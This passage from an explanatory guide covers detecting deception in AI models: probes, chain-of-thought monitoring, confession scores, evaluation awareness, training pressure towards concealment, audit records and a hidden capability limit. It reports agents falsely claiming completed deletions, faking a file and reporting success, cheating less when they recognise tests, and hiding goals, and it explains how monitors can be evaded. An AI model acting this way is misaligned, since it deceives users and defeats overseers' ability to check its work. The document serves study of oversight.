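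| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

Across 31 models, all three detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt had requested the lie. But a model that hides a goal in real use would have learned that goal in training, so the second column is more relevant. Cooney and colleagues conclude that such detectors can't yet show with confidence that a model has no hidden goal, though they may help an auditor who has other evidence.

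### Larger probes, and a question after every action

Better training data closes some of this gap. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI collected 163,016 conversations in 28 groups. Most of the lies contradict something earlier in the same conversation, so the labels are correct for any model that reads it. The team also built larger probes that combine six layers and many tokens.

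A lie detector has nothing to find in a true but misleading sentence like "I've cleared out the old records". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that some published deception probes are in effect lie detectors, so they have this limitation too. Hollinsworth and colleagues get round it with a follow-up question. After each tool call, their software adds "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fills in the answer itself, once as "No" and once as "Yes". The score is the difference between the probe's two readings:

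$$s = f(\text{No}) - f(\text{Yes})$$

If the mailbox is full of angry disputes, both readings may rise, but the difference between them stays about the same. With made-up numbers, an honest step might give 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, while a step that deletes an incriminating message might give 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The team tested this on agents that had an ordinary task and a hidden side task. In one set of environments, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, only slightly above the 97.7% reached by the best language model that read only the agent's actions. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after sabotage began than Kimi K3, another large model, did. The probes also cost far less to run.

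The agents had instructions to carry out the side task, so this is closer to the first column of Cooney's table than to a model scheming on its own. The team also set each threshold on the same steps it used to measure recall. In the second set of environments, the team had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long runs. An operator who doesn't know what the model is hiding can't ask such a precise question.

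A probe can sometimes distinguish a lie from a true statement when the text is identical, which no reader of the text can do. For example, two models may deny having the same goal in the same words when only one of them has it. On eight models trained to hide a goal, seven of them taken from the work of Cooney and colleagues, a probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC above 90% for five. The AUROC was 81% and 83% for the two gender models and 63% for one that underperforms at mathematics. For that last model, it rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, so the model may not have represented its goal when asked without one.

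The eighth model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company and behaved normally with everyone else. When the model denied doing this, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers as lies, at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense didn't have the goal when talking to free users. An auditor who runs the probe only before release could therefore miss a goal that appears only with certain customers, which is a reason to keep the probe running on live traffic.

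### False reports in everyday work

Agents already mislead users without anyone training them to. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment accounts, and added some pressure, such as an order from an authority or a file that wouldn't open. A language model then compared each agent's report with the log of what the agent had seen and done. It judged Gemini 3.1 Pro deceptive in 25% of the runs it could decide, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15%, GPT-6 Astra in 2% and Claude Opus 5 in none. The tasks were designed to elicit deception, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use.

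In a case close to the office manager's, Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to clean up a mailbox. It ran out of permitted searches and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The log directly contradicts that report. Comparing an agent's report with the log is a more reliable way to catch lies about what the agent did than inferring its beliefs, and the comparison also works with a hosted model.

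Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on these runs. They had no access to Gemini's activations, so they replayed the transcripts through a small open model and read that model's activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 97.9%, but it caught only 18.9% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. AUROC averages over every threshold, while an operator has to pick one, usually a strict one. The test had only 37 false reports, so the exact recall is uncertain.

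Goodfire's reward-hacking probes detect cheating, which a model can do without lying. The probes are built by comparing average activations on simple, artificial coding examples, yet Goodfire found that they also worked on the large open models described earlier. One reason to use probes is that they cost less than having a second language model read every transcript. Goodfire notes that one Anthropic investigation covered 481 million transcripts. Even at 2,000 tokens each, the second model would have to read nearly a trillion tokens.

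### Whether the reasoning can be trusted

A monitor that reads the chain of thought may find the plan stated outright. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, for cheating on programming tasks. They found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than reading only the actions and outputs. Cooney and colleagues also found that a language model reading the reasoning was their best detector of trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 82%. That figure overstates the detector's accuracy, because the team kept only examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

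The same choice of examples can mislead anyone who builds a detector. Smith and colleagues warn that if researchers label a run deceptive only when the model admits the deception in its reasoning, they will label every other deceptive run honest. A detector could then pass the test by recognising written admissions.

Training can break the link between a model's written reasoning and its answer. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a very small model to use hints about the right answer while inventing other reasons for it. The model got 98% of questions right with hints and 38% without, but its reasoning never mentioned a hint. Because they trained it to do this, the result shows that such reasoning can happen, but not that it is common. Written reasoning can also be irrelevant to the answer without any intent to deceive. Goodfire describes a history question on which a probe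 could read the correct answer with high confidence before the prompt had ended, yet the model still wrote that it needed to recall the answer.

How much a model can hide depends partly on how much it can do without writing out its reasoning. A long fraud takes more planning than a simple act like deleting one extra message, and Smith and colleagues noted in 2025 that the most sophisticated known cases of deception by models still relied on written reasoning.

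This protection is weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI use two abilities as rough measures of how hard a model is to monitor. The first is solving problems without a chain of thought, which improves with better pretraining and some architectural changes. The second is controlling what the chain of thought contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. A model that could hide its reasoning might not do so, but an operator who monitors only the chain of thought depends on the model's cooperation.

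### Asking the model to confess

An operator can simply ask the model whether it lied. The words of the reply may be another lie, but the probabilities behind them can still be informative. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how likely the model was to admit the lie compared with denying it:

$$s = \log p(\text{admit}) - \log p(\text{deny})$$

If a model assigns a probability of 0.05 to an admission after a lie and 0.001 after an honest answer, it will almost always answer "no" either way, but the score is much higher after the lie. On the eight models with hidden goals, this score had a median AUROC of 91.3%, about the same as the 90.8% of one of the large probes. It did worse than the best probes at catching sabotage by agents.

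Cooney and colleagues suggest going further and using reinforcement learning to train a model to confess when asked. OpenAI has also worked on this approach. The model must keep the reward it earned for the task when it admits a lie, or training would teach it to deny lying. The developer also has to know which training runs contained lies, so the shortage of reliable labels is a problem here too. A confession can cover only what the model represents as wrong. If the assistant really does represent deleting the incriminating message as "routine tidying", it would have nothing to confess, even if it were honest.

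### Training models not to scheme

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported training models against covert actions using deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written policy. Covert actions became rarer, but Smith and colleagues note that the training did not eliminate scheming. The models also sometimes recognised that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have occurred because they knew they were being observed.

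Newer models make this problem worse. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that was easy to cheat on, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%, but Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. peralice calls the result tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work and one change to the prompt.

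Those figures show how large the error could be. Suppose a model cheats in 34% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and 7% when it does. If further training leaves both rates alone but teaches it to recognise 80% of tests, measured cheating falls to

$$0.2 \times 34\% + 0.8 \times 7\% = 12.4\%$$

A developer would see nearly two thirds of the cheating disappear, while users, who don't announce tests, would see no change.

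peralice also came close to missing some of the cheating. Fable 5.2 had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code. On a first reading the descriptions were so convincing that the automatic graders seemed to be at fault.

Activations can help here, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both copies earn more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. When Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested and didn't say so. The training doesn't reward descriptions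 for being faithful, so the team checked these findings by other methods. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that look for bad behaviour (*How we measure alignment*, 2026).

### Why penalising flags can teach concealment

A developer with a good monitor will be tempted to use it in training, by reducing the reward whenever it flags a run. With a penalty $\lambda$ for each flag, the average reward is

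$$R = P(\text{task passed}) - \lambda\,P(\text{flag})$$

The numbers below are invented, with $\lambda = 1$.

| Behaviour | Task passed | Flagged | Reward without the penalty | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 40% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cheating that the monitor usually catches | 90% | 95% | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Cheating that the monitor usually misses | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 |

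Without the penalty, open and hidden cheating earn the same reward, so training does not favour concealment. The penalty makes open cheating the worst choice and hidden cheating the best. Training will then push the model towards honest work, as the developer wanted, unless the model hides its cheating even occasionally, in which case training will reinforce the hidden cheating. Baker and colleagues call this risk "promoting obfuscation" in their paper's title. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal way to measure which training pressures make such traits more common.

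The developer may be unable to tell from the monitor's output whether training has made the model cheat less or hide its cheating better. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of runs and the monitor catches 95% of them, so it flags 19% of all runs. After training, it flags 1%. Either the model now cheats in about 1% of runs and the monitor still catches 95% of them, or the model still cheats in 20% of runs and the monitor catches only 5% of them.

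Developers have also created this pressure by accident. Hollinsworth and colleagues write that training has put pressure on the chain of thought of leading models in numerous incidents. OpenAI treats the danger as a design problem for its internal monitoring system, and part of its description of that system is about avoiding incentives for agents to hide.

A developer therefore has to decide, for each signal, whether to train on it or keep it for detection. Goodfire suggests using the flags from detection to find tasks that are impossible or badly graded, and repairing those tasks before training continues. The *AgentDecept* study includes a good candidate for such a repair, a task in which an agent couldn't forward a return label because the file was unreadable. In one run, the agent told the user about the problem. In another, it wrote a fake label, sent it and reported success, and the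 automatic grader gave that run the higher score for completing the task. Correcting the grader would remove a reward for lying without training the model against any monitor.

There is some evidence that a probe can still work after being used in training. Goodfire rewarded Gemma 3 12B according to probes that detect invented facts. This could have taught the model to evade the probes, since an invented fact they missed would have earned more reward than one they caught, but the probes still worked as monitors afterwards. With the probes also running during use, invented facts fell by 58%, and each intervention cost about a ninetieth as much as one that used a language model as the judge. However, the result comes from one fairly small model and concerns invented facts, not deliberate cheating. Until someone shows the same for deception, a developer who trains against one monitor should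 keep a different one out of training, and should not pick the trained version of the model that this second monitor flags least.

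## Keeping a record that others can check

A developer may claim that it kept one monitor out of training, or that its filter catches 95% of attacks. A regulator, a customer's security team or an outside evaluator can check such claims only if the system kept adequate records while it ran.

### What a record has to contain

For each harm judgment, the record has to show an auditor which check fired, on what evidence, and under which policy version and threshold. It also has to show what the system then did and whether it told the user. A missing field can make the others hard to interpret. For example, if an operator lowers its threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 on Monday night, a score of 0.62 counts as harmless on Monday but harmful on Tuesday.

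SAFESHIELD, a system Zhou and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps a "Decision Trace". Each entry names the decision, the rule or score behind it, the evidence, the outcome and the time. One published entry is for a request that the model ignore its instructions and then explain how to make a bomb. The table compares this entry with a fuller record for the mailbox example, whose details are invented.

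| Question | SAFESHIELD's entry | Full record of a blocked deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Which check fired? | The check on incoming requests | The gateway in front of the mail server |
| On what evidence? | The text of the request | The delete call, the message number and the lawyers' register |
| Under which policy? | A rule called "block_instruction_override", with no version | Legal-hold rule, version 14 |
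| At what threshold? | None shown | None, because the rule gives a yes or a no |
| What followed? | "BLOCK", after 0 milliseconds | Call denied; the mail server confirms that the message still exists |
| Was the user told? | Not shown | Yes, with the reason |

The rule's name is more informative than the verdict. SAFESHIELD blocked this request as an attempt to override the model's instructions, so the entry isn't evidence that the system would block a plain question about bombs. An auditor would have to test that separately.

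The log needs separate fields for a check's verdict and its effect. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues had the request check keep recording its rejections but stopped the software from enforcing them. The share of harmful requests that the whole system stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. A log of only the request check's verdicts would have looked the same in both conditions.

SAFESHIELD mishandled 102 of 600 test scenarios, and its traces help locate the stage where each failure first appeared. The team didn't test whether human auditors can use the traces.

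### How far to trust the reason

| Place | Most the log can offer | What an auditor still can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The policy, a score and a guard model's written reason | Whether that reason produced the verdict |
| Activations | A score for each token | Which rule the text broke, if any |
| Chain of thought | The model's own account, sometimes citing a rule | Whether the account is true |
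| Token distribution | The probability of a refusal at each step | Whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and helped anyway |
| Finished answer or action | The full text or call, the verdict and the result | Whether a fact outside the log, such as a legal hold, changes the verdict |

A rule in ordinary code gives the most trustworthy reason for a decision, because anyone with the rule and its input can rerun it and get the same answer. A bare score from a probe is less informative than a written reason, but it contains no explanation that could mislead a reader by sounding plausible.

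An auditor can test a written reason by changing the fact it mentions. Suppose a guard model blocks a question, and its written reason is that the question names a restricted chemical. The auditor replaces the chemical with table salt and runs the same version of the guard again. If the guard still blocks the question, the chemical probably wasn't the deciding factor. The same test works on a chain of thought, but it needs more care because a model that conceals information may also behave differently when its input looks like a test.

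### Limits that users could not see

In its 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5, published on June 9, 2026, Anthropic announced a safeguard designed to work without the user's knowledge. It applied to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage. Anthropic would make Fable's answers to these requests less effective by changing the prompt, steering the activations or fine-tuning a small set of weights, rather than handing the requests to another model. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

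Anthropic wanted the limit because it feared speeding up other developers whose systems pose similar risks but may lack comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the ban would not stop developers willing to break it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who also cited national security, saying Claude should not help foreign adversaries improve their chips.

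*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explains why it hid the limit. According to Anthropic, people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model sooner with few false positives. This argument has some merit, because attackers do learn from a block which wording to change.

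Many of the critics objected to the secrecy. According to Understanding AI, the researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned", and others worried that academics could no longer benchmark it reliably. Goldman reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolies.

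Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the limit itself. Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, so he thought the frontier would keep advancing while power became more concentrated. Making the limit visible doesn't address that objection, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy late on June 10. In the apps, flagged requests now go to Claude Opus 4.8 and users can see the switch, as was already the case for requests on cybersecurity and biology. By default, programs that call Fable through Anthropic's main developer interface get a refusal labelled with a category. Developers can instead choose an automatic switch to another model, with the switch noted in the response. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

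It also rewrote the system card. A changelog dated June 11 records the change, but the rewritten passage no longer lists the three methods or the 0.03% estimate. Anyone investigating an odd answer from June 9 or 10 needs the earlier text, which is a good reason to put a policy version in every record.

### Why a weakened answer is hard to detect

The user can see a block because the answer stops or a notice appears. Changing the prompt, the activations or the weights only shifts the probabilities of the next tokens, so the answer can still be fluent and on topic. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes the promise in the original card that Claude would "still respond helpfully".

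Answers vary in quality, so one poor answer doesn't prove that a model has a hidden limit. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of a set of programming tasks, and a hidden limit lowers this to 65%. By the usual statistical standards, a tester would need about 140 tasks with the limit and another 140 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only the company can switch the limit off, so an outsider can't run the tasks without it. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, so users might have noticed a cruder version.

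Secrecy also stops users from reporting mistakes. The writer whose question about protein went to a weaker model could see the switch and complain. A researcher who got a worse answer without being told about the limit would probably have blamed the model or the prompt. Outsiders therefore had almost no way to check Anthropic's statement that the hidden limit had very few false positives.

An operator that hides an intervention from users can still log the method, its strength and the requests affected. An auditor should ask for a list of every such intervention and a way to run the model with and without each one.

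### What a clean sample rules out

Reviewing flagged exchanges shows what share of a check's flags are wrong. Somebody also has to read unflagged exchanges to find out what the check misses.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged exchanges, chosen at random, and find no harm. If a share $p$ of all unflagged exchanges were harmful, the chance of this result would be

$$(1-p)^{3000}$$

This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 missed cases in a million unflagged exchanges.

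Reviewing a random sample of exchanges is a weak test of a filter when harm is rare. If 100 in every million exchanges are harmful and the filter catches none of them, a sample of 3,000 will contain 0.3 harmful exchanges on average. Reviewers would find none 74% of the time, so the filter would usually pass.

Nor does the sample say much about recall. If the filter correctly flagged 95 harmful exchanges and missed at most 1,000, its recall is at least

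$$\frac{95}{95+1000} \approx 9\%$$

and could be anything from there to 100%.

Reviewers can find more misses by reading more of the exchanges that scored just below the threshold. They sort unflagged traffic into groups by score and estimate the total number of misses as

$$\hat{M} = \sum_g N_g\,\frac{k_g}{n_g}$$

where $N_g$ is the number of exchanges in group $g$, $n_g$ the number they read and $k_g$ the number they found harmful. Say 10,000 exchanges scored just below the threshold and 990,000 scored lower. Reviewers read 1,500 from each group and find 6 harmful ones in the first and none in the second. The estimate is 40 misses, all near the threshold.

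The low-scoring group could still contain up to about 1,980 more, a looser limit than the simple random sample gave. Ignoring that group would be risky, because a jailbreak that gets past the check may well get a low score. A second, different check can help choose which low-scoring exchanges to read, but it won't find harm that both checks miss.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss one harmful exchange in five, the upper limit from the random sample rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Reading 3,000 exchanges at five minutes each takes 250 hours.

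### Records and privacy

Reviewers can read only what the provider has kept, and many customers don't want the provider to keep anything. Banks, hospitals and law firms often buy access to a model under "zero data retention", which means the provider stores no prompts or answers after responding.

Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models when it released Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company now keeps prompts and answers for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Its staff can't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as after an automatic flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records every access, so someone can check the reviewers too.

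Customers in regulated industries said the data retention was hard to accept. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative, developed with more than 100 customers, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. According to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, OpenAI had announced a system with a similar aim, Private Safety Processing, in August.

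Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that conversations are stored in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems look for patterns across requests and send the customer a "Safety Case" when they find one. The case contains no prompts or answers, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the stored conversations.

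This works well when the customer is the victim. If someone steals a bank's login and uses it for a cyberattack, the bank's own security team gets the flag, can open the stored text and has a strong reason to act. It works less well when the customer is misusing the model, because the flag goes to the people responsible.

This arrangement also divides the evidence between the customer, who has the text, and Anthropic or the cloud provider, which runs the detector. Anthropic says human reviewers add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, but here its own staff can't review flags or sample unflagged traffic for misses. Customers could do the sampling and share only the counts. If twenty customers each labelled 150 random exchanges, they would provide 3,000 in total, although the result would describe only those customers' traffic rather than all of Anthropic's.

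Zero retention also has exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years even under a zero-retention arrangement. A customer should ask how that exception applies to text in the customer's own storage.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most direct rules on logging, but they cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For most of these systems, the article doesn't list which fields to record, so it doesn't expressly require a policy version, a threshold or a note of what the user was told.

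Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. A bank that used Fable 5 to screen applicants therefore couldn't rely on records that Anthropic deletes after 30 days. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed postponing that date in November 2025, so an operator has to check which date applies.

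Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a company uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The company must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR also limits how long a company may keep personal data, so an operator can't store every conversation indefinitely in case of an audit.

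California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but not to log each harm judgment.

The European rights to an explanation will rarely cover an ordinary chatbot refusal, because such a refusal seldom has legal or similarly serious effects. A weakened answer to a programming question seldom has such effects either, so those rights would probably not have helped the researchers affected by Fable's hidden limits.
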